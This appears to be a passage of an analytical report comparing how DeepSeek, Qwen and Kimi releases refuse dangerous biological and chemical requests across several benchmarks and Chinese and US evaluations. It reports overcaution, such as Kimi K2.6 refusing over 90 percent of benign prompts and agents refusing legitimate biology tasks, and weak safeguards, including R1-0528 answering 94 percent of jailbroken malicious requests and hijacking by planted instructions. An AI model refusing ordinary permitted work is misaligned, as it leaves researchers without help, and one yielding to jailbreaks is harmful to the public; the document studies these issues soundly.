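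J has two values because either the dual-use prompts or the 15 plainly harmful ones can count as the dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues mainly use the dual-use prompts, while the online results table, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, uses the plainly harmful ones, so Qwen3-Next has a J of 0.06 in one place and 0.45 in another.

Of the three families, only DeepSeek has two releases in RefusalBench, so the benchmark can't show a trend for Qwen or Kimi. The company behind the benchmark has since added newer models from Anthropic, NVIDIA and MiniMax to the online table, but no later DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi releases.

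### Research requests and plainly harmful ones

Three of these four releases refused almost none of the dual-use prompts, but this is weak evidence of a fault. The prompts describe ordinary research tasks involving dangerous targets that people need protection from. A scientist who wants a protein that binds to a toxin, for example, may be working on a treatment. A developer could reasonably decide that its model should help with such tasks, and would then intend a refusal rate near zero. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that independent experts would have to judge which refusals on such prompts were warranted.

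A high refusal rate on research-framed requests isn't good evidence of safety either. Wintermute et al. (2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that resembled research but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the legitimate tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the legitimate tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. Provider filters triggered most of the refusals before the agent began reasoning about the task, which means much of the measured refusal was a reaction to the subject rather than the danger.

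The 15 plainly harmful prompts are a better test because a research purpose can't excuse answering them. V3.2 refused one of 75 trials, which is hard to justify under any policy. But Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 also refused one each, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 8. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that a model's country of origin predicts how often it refuses benign prompts, though they had too few models to detect a moderate effect.

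Qwen3-Next falls in between, refusing about half of the plainly harmful trials and a tenth or less of everything else. It seems to detect openly malicious requests much better than risky ones phrased as research. Qwen2.5's mixed results in the early-2025 tests followed a similar pattern.

### Did V3.2 really refuse less than R1?

On the plainly harmful prompts, R1 refused 14.7 percent of trials (95 percent confidence interval 8.4 to 24.4 percent) and V3.2 refused 1.3 percent (0.2 to 7.2 percent). These published intervals don't overlap, which normally indicates a real difference. If each model had received 75 separate requests, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.5 percent of the time.

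But each model received 15 different requests, five times each. A model that declines a request once is likely to decline it again, so the repeats add less information than new requests would. If the five trials of a request nearly always came out the same way, there would be only about 15 independent results per model. The margin of error on the 13-point difference would then grow from about 8 points to about 19, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant. The 15 requests also came from just eight templates, which reduces the variety further.

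Whether chance could explain the difference depends mostly on how many different requests R1 refused. If its 11 refusals came from only three requests, two refused every time and one refused once, then R1 was stricter than V3.2 on at most three requests, and chance alone would produce a three-to-nothing split a quarter of the time. If R1 instead refused 11 different requests once each, it was stricter on at least ten and V3.2 was stricter on at most one. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1 percent of the time. The published totals fit both cases, but Weidener and colleagues have also released refusal classifications for each model, which may show how many different requests R1 refused.

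On the dual-use prompts in the main set, R1 gave a partial answer with explicit reservations in 36.2 percent of trials, compared with 11.5 percent for V3.2, which answered in full in 87.2 percent. Each figure is based on 47 different prompts, so the gap is probably real, and it is indirect evidence that V3.2 is less cautious. But across the nine models that often gave such partial answers, only about a third of those answers cited a safety reason, so some of R1's reservations may have been about the science.

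The comparison also has problems that more prompts wouldn't solve. Weidener and colleagues don't say whether they used the January or the May 2025 version of R1, or whether V3.2 had its reasoning switched on. R1's refusal rate also depended on the system prompt. On 36 of the main prompts, it refused nothing under the standard system prompt, 15.0 percent with no system prompt, and 31.1 percent when told to decline anything that might help someone create harmful biological agents. The 15-point difference between the standard prompt and no prompt is as large as the gap between R1 and V3.2 on the plainly harmful prompts. Both models had the same system prompt in the main test, so the comparison is fair, but a different prompt might have reversed the result.

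It is therefore uncertain whether refusals fell between R1 and V3.2, though the best guess is that they fell somewhat. A meaningful rise is much less likely, because even at the edge of the wide 19-point margin, V3.2 would be only about 5 points stricter than R1. This agrees with BioTIER, where V3.1, released a few months before V3.2, came last.

Together, BioTIER and RefusalBench suggest that DeepSeek's models refused biological requests no more often at the end of 2025 than at the start, and that V4 Pro was then a partial improvement. Neither benchmark can show whether V4 Pro is stricter than R1, the model that drew the original criticism, because BioTIER did not include R1 and RefusalBench did not include V4 Pro. Concordia AI reports a more favorable trend than the two benchmarks do.

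### The conflict over Kimi K2.6

In RefusalBench, K2.6 refused 94.6 percent of trials on the main prompts, more than any other model. It refused 91.5 percent of the benign ones, so J was only 0.953 − 0.915 = 0.038. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as blanket refusal regardless of risk. In BioTIER, however, it refused under 30 percent of dangerous prompts and almost no harmless ones. If both results describe the model itself, K2.6 declines to help with a harmless human protein but answers most questions about dangerous pathogens.

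Differences between the prompts could be part of the explanation. RefusalBench's prompts call for a complete design procedure, while BioTIER's harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual. The subject alone can't be the trigger, because BioTIER's harmless set includes six prompts on protein engineering and six on structural biology, and K2.6 refused at most about three of the set's 144 prompts. K2.6 also doesn't seem to refuse practical requests in general, since many of the dangerous BioTIER prompts it answered were practical.

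The system prompt is an unlikely cause. RefusalBench used one that told models to answer as completely as possible, which should reduce refusals. BioTIER's description mentions no system prompt. Weidener and colleagues tested other wordings, but not on Kimi.

The access route is a more plausible explanation for the conflict between the two benchmarks. RefusalBench reached its models through Anthropic's API, Amazon's Bedrock service and OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts. RefusalBench doesn't say which host served K2.6. In spring 2026 both Moonshot AI and the hosting company DeepInfra offered it, and Moonshot's own service has a filter. Anzen Research, a small auditor that later tested Kimi K3, used two configurations and describes one as less filtered than the other, so filtering can depend on how a Kimi model is accessed. But both benchmarks count a filter's block as a refusal,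 so a filter could explain the conflict only if the two tests used different hosts or a host changed its filter between May and June.

Empty replies are another possible explanation. A reasoning model can reach its output limit before it begins its answer, so the tester receives an empty reply. BioTIER's graders would have looked at the reasoning instead. On the 15 plainly harmful prompts, RefusalBench's program counted an empty reply as a refusal, which could have inflated K2.6's perfect score. On the main prompts, an empty reply should have been labeled "non-responsive", and K2.6 got that label in only 0.9 percent of dual-use trials, against 94.9 percent for direct refusal. Empty replies can therefore explain the main result only if the testing software mistook them for filtered replies, which it recorded as direct refusals without showing them to the graders. Weidener and colleagues report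 nothing to suggest that this happened.

None of this settles whether K2.6 wrote its own refusals or a filter produced them. The company says it stores the text of every reply to the main prompts, so someone could probably find out quickly by reading K2.6's replies to the benign ones. Running the downloaded weights on both sets of prompts would be a better test, because it would remove any filter. A separate outside evaluation of K2.5 doesn't help, because it concerns the earlier model.

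Until someone does this, K2.6's 75 refusals out of 75 are weak evidence about its safety training. A model that refused 91.5 percent of requests regardless of content would refuse all 15 of the plainly harmful ones about a quarter of the time. The rise from 55 to 74 refused prompts in BioTIER is better evidence that Kimi became stricter, though it is a much smaller change.

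## What have Chinese evaluators found from release to release?

Concordia AI, the Beijing group behind the Risk Index, found in its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, that biological and chemical risk rose and then fell across DeepSeek's and Qwen's releases. Refusal rates from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory partly support this for DeepSeek, because R1-0528, the May 2025 revision of R1, refused more biological and chemical requests than V3-0324, released that March. Whether they support it for Qwen depends on whether the newer model reasons before it replies. Two other Chinese bodies have tested several releases from both families, but their main findings do not show a trend. Hardly any of this work covers Kimi.

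### How the Risk Index works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers and scores each one separately for biological risk, chemical risk, cyberattacks and loss of control (a model acting against its operators' wishes).

In each of these areas, Concordia AI first tests models for dangerous capability, which produces a Capability Score, and then for safe behavior, which produces a Safety Score. The capability tests include BioLP-Bench for biology, where a model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail, and the WMDP questions for chemistry. The safety tests include harmful questions from SOSBench for both biology and chemistry, and from SciKnowEval for biology. Concordia AI combines the two scores into the Risk Index, which goes up with capability and down with safety.

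A simplified index shows how the two parts interact:

risk = capability × (1 − safety)

Suppose risk equals capability × (1 − safety), with both scores running from 0 to 1. Concordia AI uses a different formula, but its risk measure also rises with capability and falls with safety. If a developer's first release scores 0.5 for capability and 0.4 for safety, its risk is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The next release reasons better but refuses no more than the first, so its scores are 0.7 and 0.4 and its risk rises to 0.42. The third release is more capable still, at 0.75, but its safety score of 0.65 lowers its risk to about 0.26.

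But the third release could also have been a smaller model with a capability of 0.45 and an unchanged safety score of 0.4. Its risk index would then be nearly the same, at 0.27, with no improvement in refusals. So a lower index alone doesn't show that a developer has added safety training.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in the 2025 report

Concordia AI found that both biological and chemical risk spiked early and then declined for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices throughout, while the biological risk index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply.

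Concordia AI also reported that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the previous year, by 38 percent for biology and 17 percent for chemistry. This is compatible with the declines for DeepSeek and Qwen, because the figure is the highest score to date and a safer release can't lower it.

Reasoning models probably account for much of the early spike. Concordia AI found that, across all developers, reasoning models had far higher Capability Scores than other models but roughly the same Safety Scores, which corresponds to the step from 0.30 to 0.42 in the example above. The original R1 is the obvious candidate for DeepSeek, but this is an inference because Concordia AI describes the trend by family.

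The report is less encouraging about refusals across the whole field:

| Harmful requests | Models refusing over 80% | Models at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, SciKnowEval | 40% of models | 35% of models refused under half |
| Biology, SOSBench | 15% of models | 35% of models refused under a fifth |
| Chemistry, SOSBench | 30% of models | 25% of models refused under two-fifths |

Across the field, chemical refusal rates had barely improved in a year and scores on the WMDP chemistry questions had risen only slightly, so it is not obvious why chemical risk fell for DeepSeek and Qwen. These two families may have improved while others got worse. Their later releases may also have done worse on the capability tests, or the declines in risk may have been small. The declines are therefore weaker evidence of better safety training than they first appear.

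### The 2026 updates

Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 on 29 May. According to its headline, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Misuse includes biological and chemical weapons, so the headline is consistent with the BioTIER results from the same spring, in which the newest DeepSeek and Qwen models refused more than the oldest ones tested. But misuse also includes cyberattacks, and the headline describes the whole field, so it can't show that DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi improved, or that models refused more chemical requests.

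Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August, AI Safety in China announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The announcement came eleven weeks after news that misuse safeguards were improving.

If the tests and the scale stayed the same, a change in the models alone is unlikely to explain such a rise. In the simplified index, a model with a capability of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.6 has a risk of 0.32. A successor with perfect capability and the same safety score would have a risk of 0.40, only a quarter higher. Tripling the original risk would require near-perfect capability and almost no refusals, but safeguards were getting stronger. By comparison, the record index for biology had risen by 38 percent in the year covered by the first report.

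The new version of the platform therefore probably explains at least part of the severalfold rise. If Concordia AI compared new scores with old ones, the rise might reflect only a change of scale, but if it rescored older models with harder tests, the rise would be real. For example, older models might score 0.05 on a difficult new task and recent ones 0.20, a fourfold increase in capability that the earlier, easier tests would have missed. The rise may also have come mostly from cyberattack or loss-of-control risks rather than biological or chemical ones.

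Scoring the same weights, such as R1's or Qwen3's, under both versions would distinguish between these explanations. Without that comparison, the August announcement is not good evidence that the earlier decline in DeepSeek's and Qwen's risk has reversed.

### Refusal rates from Shanghai AI Laboratory

Refusal rates are easier to interpret than a combined index, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published them for individual releases. The July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers 18 models, some with reasoning both on and off, making 21 configurations. Two are from DeepSeek, eight are from Qwen and none are from Kimi.

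The laboratory used SciKnowEval's harmful questions, 297 in biology and 454 in chemistry, and the biology and chemistry parts of SOSBench. (It counts 600 SOSBench prompts per subject, whereas the benchmark's own figure is 500.) It ran every model once on each prompt with the same testing software. These are the refusal rates, in percent, with some US models for comparison:

| Model | Biology, SciKnowEval | Biology, SOSBench | Chemistry, SciKnowEval | Chemistry, SOSBench |
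|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 54.9 | 12.8 | 3.3 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 84.5 | 50.4 | 18.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 12.9 | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.0 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.6 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 53.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 41.4 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 82.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 66.0 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 79.1 | 31.8 | 13.0 | 72.2 |
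| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 35.7 | 19.0 | 3.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 56.0 | 10.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1 | 64.6 | 4.2 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 93.6 | 87.7 | 21.8 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 74.0 | 92.7 | 81.3 |

(QwQ-32B is a reasoning model that Alibaba built from Qwen2.5.)

The laboratory did not include harmless requests in these tests, so over-refusal is unknown and Youden's J can't be calculated. Llama 3.1 8B looks excellent, but it might also refuse many ordinary science questions.

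These results are not independent of Concordia AI's. The two organizations wrote the underlying risk framework together, Concordia AI collaborated on the July report, and its platform uses several of the same benchmarks. A flaw in a shared benchmark would affect both organizations' results.

### DeepSeek: V3-0324 and R1-0528

R1-0528 refused more often than V3-0324 on all four sets, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. On the SciKnowEval chemistry questions, for example, R1-0528 refused 84 of 454 and V3-0324 refused 15.

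This reverses the order from the start of 2025, when the original R1 gave far more harmful answers on HarmBench than the original V3. Either R1 became stricter in its May revision, V3 became laxer in its March revision, or the two tests measure different behavior. The laboratory did not test the January R1 or the December V3, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

The results help with the open question of whether long reasoning or a lack of safety training weakened the original R1's refusals. R1-0528 also reasons at length, yet it refused more than V3-0324, which doesn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals on SOSBench rose from 67.9 to 95.6 percent in biology and from 78.4 to 93.9 percent in chemistry when the laboratory switched on the model's reasoning. So reasoning doesn't have to weaken refusals, and how a developer trains a reasoning model probably matters more.

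R1-0528, the May revision of R1, may also explain why R1 refused plainly harmful requests more often than the newer V3.2 in RefusalBench. If Weidener and colleagues used that revision, they compared V3.2 with a model that was already stricter than DeepSeek's general models.

The 3.3 percent chemical refusal rate in the early-2025 baseline is for V3-0324, the March revision of V3, not the original release from December 2024. It therefore conflicts less directly with the original's good result on HarmBench than it seemed to.

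### Qwen: from 2.5 to 3

The laboratory tested the Qwen generations at two matching sizes, about 8 and 32 billion parameters, so they can be compared at those sizes. It tested no Qwen3 counterpart to Qwen2.5-72B.

With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B refused clearly more often than Qwen2.5-32B on three of the four sets and about as often on the fourth, SOSBench biology. Its refusal rate rose from 38.0 to 79.1 percent on the SciKnowEval biology questions and from 52.1 to 72.2 percent on SOSBench chemistry.

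But Qwen3 reasons by default, and the improvement disappears when reasoning is on. On SciKnowEval, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B refused about as often as Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, respectively, in both biology and chemistry. On SOSBench, Qwen3-32B refused less often than Qwen2.5-32B (19.0 versus 33.1 percent in biology and 41.8 versus 52.1 percent in chemistry), while Qwen3-8B refused more often than Qwen2.5-7B in both subjects.

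QwQ-32B is arguably the better baseline for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, since both are reasoning models of the same size. Their results on three sets are too close to separate with confidence. On SOSBench chemistry, Qwen3-32B refused 41.8 percent of prompts and QwQ-32B refused 33.7 percent, probably a real but modest improvement.

Qwen3 showed little or no progress in its default setting but a large gain in its faster setting, so an evaluator's conclusion would depend on which setting it tested. An evaluator that moved from a reasoning Qwen3 model to the July 2025 Instruct model could likewise record a jump in refusals even if Alibaba had not changed its safety training.

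### Why chemical refusal rates differ so much

The lowest figures in the table all come from the SciKnowEval chemistry questions. Qwen2.5-72B refused 6 of 454, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on refused 14, and V3-0324 refused 15. From these figures alone, the models appear to have practically no chemical safeguards.

The same three models refused between 42 and 54 percent of the chemical requests in SOSBench. Those rates are still poor, but models without safeguards would not refuse about half of these dangerous requests, so the SOSBench results do not support such a strong conclusion.

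US models show a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 75.4 percent of the SOSBench chemistry requests but only 4.2 percent of the SciKnowEval ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 83.2 percent and 21.8 percent. Ten of the 21 configurations refused less than a tenth of the SciKnowEval chemistry questions. Eight were DeepSeek or Qwen models, and the other two were Gemini and a model from Mistral.

The most likely explanation is that many of the SciKnowEval questions resemble ordinary chemistry questions. Industry and teaching laboratories use many hazardous substances, so developers may have decided to allow questions about them. However, the laboratory calls the questions explicitly dangerous, and Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly all of them. Chemists would have to judge each question to determine how many deserve a refusal. Until they do, the set is more useful for comparing releases than for measuring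 how dangerous any one of them is.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concludes that chemical safeguards are weaker than biological ones. That holds for SciKnowEval, but on SOSBench 18 of the 21 configurations, including all ten from DeepSeek and Qwen, refused a larger share of chemical requests than biological ones. V3-0324 refused 47.6 percent of the chemical requests on SOSBench and 12.8 percent of the biological ones. The subject with the weaker safeguards therefore depends on the benchmark, and the difference between subjects may be due more to how people wrote the prompts than to safety training.

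Changes between releases were broadly similar for chemistry and biology. DeepSeek's May model refused more often on both chemical sets. Qwen's refusals rose between releases with reasoning off, but with reasoning on they were flat on one set and mixed on the other.

### The laboratory's combined score

Shanghai AI Laboratory also combines knowledge and refusals into a safety score, and unlike the simplified index above, this is a formula that an evaluator really used. A higher score means a safer model. The biology score is the average of four numbers:

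- 100 minus the WMDP biology score;
- 100 minus the score on predicting whether proteins are toxic;
- the refusal rate on SciKnowEval;
- the refusal rate on SOSBench.

The chemistry score has the same structure but includes three knowledge tests and two refusal rates.

The laboratory then sets a "yellow line", below which it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For biology, it uses the human expert score on WMDP (60.5), an assumed expert score of 80 on toxicity, and two refusal rates of 80 percent. This gives a line of (39.5 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 4 ≈ 55. The same method puts the chemistry line at 51.3.

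Applying the formula to the published results gives these scores:

| Model | Biology (line: 55) | Chemistry (line: 51.3) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 29 | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 28 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 37 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 21 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning off | 57 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 68 |

None of the ten DeepSeek and Qwen configurations reaches either line. Among the other models, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B reach the biology line, and only Llama reaches the chemistry line, partly because it knows less chemistry than most of the others. The laboratory calls its lines preliminary and says only that it can't rule out that most models belong in the yellow zone. It adds that it made little effort to draw out the models' full abilities, and that multiple-choice tests are a poor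 approximation of a real threat.

Large changes in refusals can have little effect on a combined score. DeepSeek's chemistry score rose only from 35 to 39 between V3-0324 and R1-0528, even though refusals on the SciKnowEval questions increased more than fivefold. The score averages refusal rates on two chemical question sets with results from three knowledge tests, where better performance lowers the score. R1-0528 refused more on both chemical sets, which added 5.7 points, but its better knowledge results took away 1.8. Because each refusal rate makes up a fifth of the score, going from refusing none of the SciKnowEval questions to refusing all of them would add only 20 points.

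### The February 2026 edition

Shanghai AI Laboratory did not repeat these tests on newer releases. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* updates its assessments of cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It still lists the biological and chemical tests in its overview of risks but adds no new results for them, so it has no refusal rates that can be compared with those from July 2025.

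The new edition includes Moonshot AI's September 2025 revision of K2, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B from the July 2025 update, and Qwen3-Max. Results on the biological and chemical prompts would have been Kimi's first in this series and would have shown whether the Qwen update changed anything. The newly selected models include none from DeepSeek, although its V3-0324 and R1-0528 still appear in the self-replication results.

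In July 2025, the laboratory observed that newly released models were gradually becoming less safe on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI agents. It did not include biology or chemistry in that warning. The omission is weak evidence that safety in those areas was not getting worse overall, but it does not show that any of the three families was improving.

### FlagEval and CAICT

FlagEval is an evaluation team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute. Its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compares reasoning models with versions that don't reason, mostly on academic problems and puzzles but also on harmful requests.

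In the safety part, a language model checks for two things that ordinary refusal rates can miss: whether each answer contains enough detail to help with a harmful activity, and whether the written reasoning contains harmful material when the final answer is safe. Higher figures are worse on both measures, unlike with a refusal rate. The second measure is particularly relevant to open-weight models because anyone who runs one can read its reasoning, so a refusal in the final answer does little good if the reasoning already contains a dangerous procedure.

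The team's main safety finding is that open-weight reasoning models may be more vulnerable to harmful requests and to jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals). This finding is tentative and describes a group of models, not a trend across releases. It fits R1's results from early 2025 and the low refusal rates of QwQ-32B and of Qwen3-32B with reasoning on. R1-0528 is at least a partial exception, since it refused more than DeepSeek's general model in the Shanghai tests.

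DeepSeek's releases are hard to compare in *FlagEval Findings Report* for two reasons. DeepSeek replaced V3 and R1 with V3.1 on its API in August 2025, during the tests, so the team used a mixture of DeepSeek's own service and other hosts. A difference between V3.1 and an earlier model could therefore partly reflect the host. The team also chose small sets of new problems over large existing ones, and it warns that many of its margins of error are wide. If a category has 20 prompts, a different result on two of them shifts the rate by 10 percentage points. The team ran each problem four times, but repeats do little to make up for having few prompts.

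The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, grades AI models by risk. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes CAICT's tests from July 2025. CAICT evaluated two models from DeepSeek, nine from Qwen and four from Zhipu, the maker of GLM. Of these 15 models, it graded one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. The other two presumably received a worse grade.

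Most of CAICT's results are anonymized, but the totals are enough to work out a minimum for DeepSeek and Qwen combined. Only four of the models came from Zhipu, so at least five of the nine medium-risk models were from DeepSeek or Qwen. If the remaining two models got a worse grade, at least seven of the eleven DeepSeek and Qwen models were at medium risk or above.

That is not enough to follow either family over time. With nine models, CAICT could probably have shown how risk changed across Qwen's releases or sizes if it had said which model received each grade. The grades also cover safety and security in general, so a model could earn a medium grade for reasons unrelated to weapons. The results are therefore not evidence about biological or chemical refusals. CAICT has since launched a new round of evaluations for 2026 and is recruiting companies through an industry alliance.

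### Can a falling Risk Index be squared with very low refusal rates?

Concordia AI found that risk was falling, which seems to conflict with several results for the same model families. Qwen3-32B refused 3.1 percent of the SciKnowEval chemistry questions with reasoning on, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 percent of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER.

Most of the conflict disappears because the index measures change between releases, while a refusal rate measures how often a single model refuses. In the simplified index, a model with a capability of 0.8 that refuses 5 percent of dangerous requests has a risk of 0.76. If its successor is equally capable and refuses 20 percent, risk falls by about a sixth, to 0.64, but the successor still answers four out of five dangerous requests. Similarly, in chemistry, DeepSeek's R1-0528 had a better combined score than V3-0324 but still answered more than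 four-fifths of the SciKnowEval questions.

The choice of prompts can explain much of the rest. In the same round of testing, V3-0324 refused 54.9 percent of the harmful biology questions in one set and 12.8 percent in another. With a gap that large, it isn't surprising that the closely related V3.1 refused so few of the BioTIER prompts. For chemistry, Concordia AI's published findings on refusals come from SOSBench, where DeepSeek and Qwen do far better than on SciKnowEval. If Concordia AI's chemical index leaves out the SciKnowEval questions, near-zero refusals on them would not affect the index.

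So the two kinds of result can both be correct. It is less certain that better safety training caused the fall in the index. For DeepSeek, R1-0528's higher refusal rates make that plausible, at least up to May 2025. But V3.1, which replaced R1 on DeepSeek's API in August, came last in BioTIER, so whatever made R1-0528 stricter may not have carried over. Confirming this would require testing the January R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on the same prompts.

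Qwen's decline in risk has a possible explanation that is simpler than new safety training. If the Qwen models that Concordia AI tested went from reasoning models to ones that answer directly, that switch could have produced most of the decline. Turning reasoning off raised Qwen3-32B's combined score from 21 to 37 in biology and from 35 to 46 in chemistry, and both gains are larger than DeepSeek's from V3-0324 to R1-0528. The BioTIER increase from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 is better evidence that Alibaba's models became stricter, but Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, after the period in which Concordia AI first saw Qwen's risk fall.

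## What did outside tests of single later releases find?

Most outside tests of a single new DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi release did not cover biological or chemical safeguards. Of the few that covered biological requests, two compared the models' refusals with those of contemporary US models. These were an evaluation of Kimi K2.5 and a US government test that included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, and both found that the Chinese models refused much less often. No comparable test of Qwen3, Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.7 seems to exist.

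The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has examined several DeepSeek and Kimi releases, but its reports mostly concern cyberattacks, programming, mathematics and general science.

### DeepSeek-R1-0528 and V3.1

CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The main results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, cover performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption, but not biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also gave the models science exams that include biology and chemistry, but those measure ordinary academic knowledge.

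The closest result covers malicious requests in general. When CAISI used a common technique for getting past refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their downloaded weights and that its examples of misuse were phishing and malware. Like Cisco's test of the original R1, this is good evidence of weak safeguards overall, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses requests about weapons.

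NIST's evaluation also describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, although V3.1 came out almost three months later. This fits the Shanghai results, where R1-0528 refused more than V3-0324, and BioTIER, where V3.1 came last. But it is only weak evidence of change between releases, because "secure" here means resistant to jailbreaks and to hijacking, in which instructions planted in an email or document take over an AI agent. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of the jailbroken requests, so the other two models can't have been more than 6 points worse, which is too narrow a range to rank releases well.

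President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. CAISI's assignment was therefore political as well as technical, which is a reason to be careful with the summary's choice of comparisons, though anyone can download the same DeepSeek weights and check the public benchmark results.

### Kimi K2, K2 Thinking and Qwen3 Thinking

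*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few early biological comparisons that included Kimi and Qwen. In August 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss and wanted to know whether this would add to what people could already get from open-weight models, so it tested R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on biology alongside its own models. The Qwen model was probably the July 2025 version, since it came out too late for part of the testing.

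The main yardstick was a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained further to be as capable as possible in biology. The company did not release that version. It gave the Chinese models no such training:

| Test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | Chinese models compared with the specially trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice answers about practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | K2 about equal |
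| ProtocolQA | The mistake in a laboratory procedure | 54% | R1-0528 slightly lower |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers to questions about biological threats | About 20% | All three about equal |
| TroubleshootingBench | The cause of a failed experiment, using procedures that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with doctorates | All three clearly lower |

On Gryphon Free Response, the specially trained gpt-oss beat the expert baseline, so the three Chinese models presumably came close to it or beat it too. This is the most worrying of the four results because Gryphon is the only test whose questions are openly about threats. Finding faults in laboratory procedures was much harder for all the models, and even the specially trained gpt-oss scored below the experts.

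SecureBio ran four more biology tests for OpenAI. R1-0528, with a web browser, scored about 3 to 5 points below the specially trained gpt-oss. SecureBio finished before K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so it did not test either model.

These comparisons measure ability and provide little information about refusals. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues mention that other models also refused, but the team worked around those refusals to measure the models' knowledge. They don't report how often each model initially refused, which would have been more useful for tracking safety training.

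OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. If rival open-weight models already had about as much knowledge, releasing gpt-oss would do little additional harm, and the company cited this in its decision to release it. But the set-up mostly favored OpenAI's model, since the Chinese models received neither the extra training nor the same tools. Their ability was probably higher than the results suggest, which makes the finding more credible. The study did not test chemistry separately.

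K2 Thinking received less attention. CAISI evaluated it in November 2025 on cyberattacks, programming, science and mathematics, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The only test of what the model would decline to discuss covered political censorship, and CAISI did not report how the model responded to requests about weapons.

### Kimi K2.5

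*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), is the most direct outside test of a single Kimi release. It found that K2.5 had similar dual-use ability to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but refused far less often. K2.5 would therefore probably give a malicious user more useful answers than either US model.

BioTIER supports the finding on refusals. K2.5 refused 55 of the 398 dangerous prompts in BioTIER (14 percent), while OpenAI's GPT-5 models refused between 47 and 73 percent. Two separate groups reached the same conclusion using different comparisons, so it is fairly safe to say that K2.5 was more willing than leading US models to answer dangerous biological questions.

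It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from Moonshot AI's safety training, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are closed and their providers' filters may account for some of their refusals. US models can also refuse too much, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in BioTIER, so a researcher might prefer some of K2.5's answers to Claude's refusals.

The comparison with US models also can't show whether Moonshot AI was improving. K2.5 could have refused more often than both K2 and K2 Thinking and still have refused far less often than GPT-5.2.

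### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April, the month of its release, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading US models. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in cyberattack, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It again did not test biological or chemical safeguards.

CAISI has, however, given most of these releases the same science exam, GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that defeat most people outside the field. The scores show how general scientific ability changed while CAISI was not yet reporting biological refusals:

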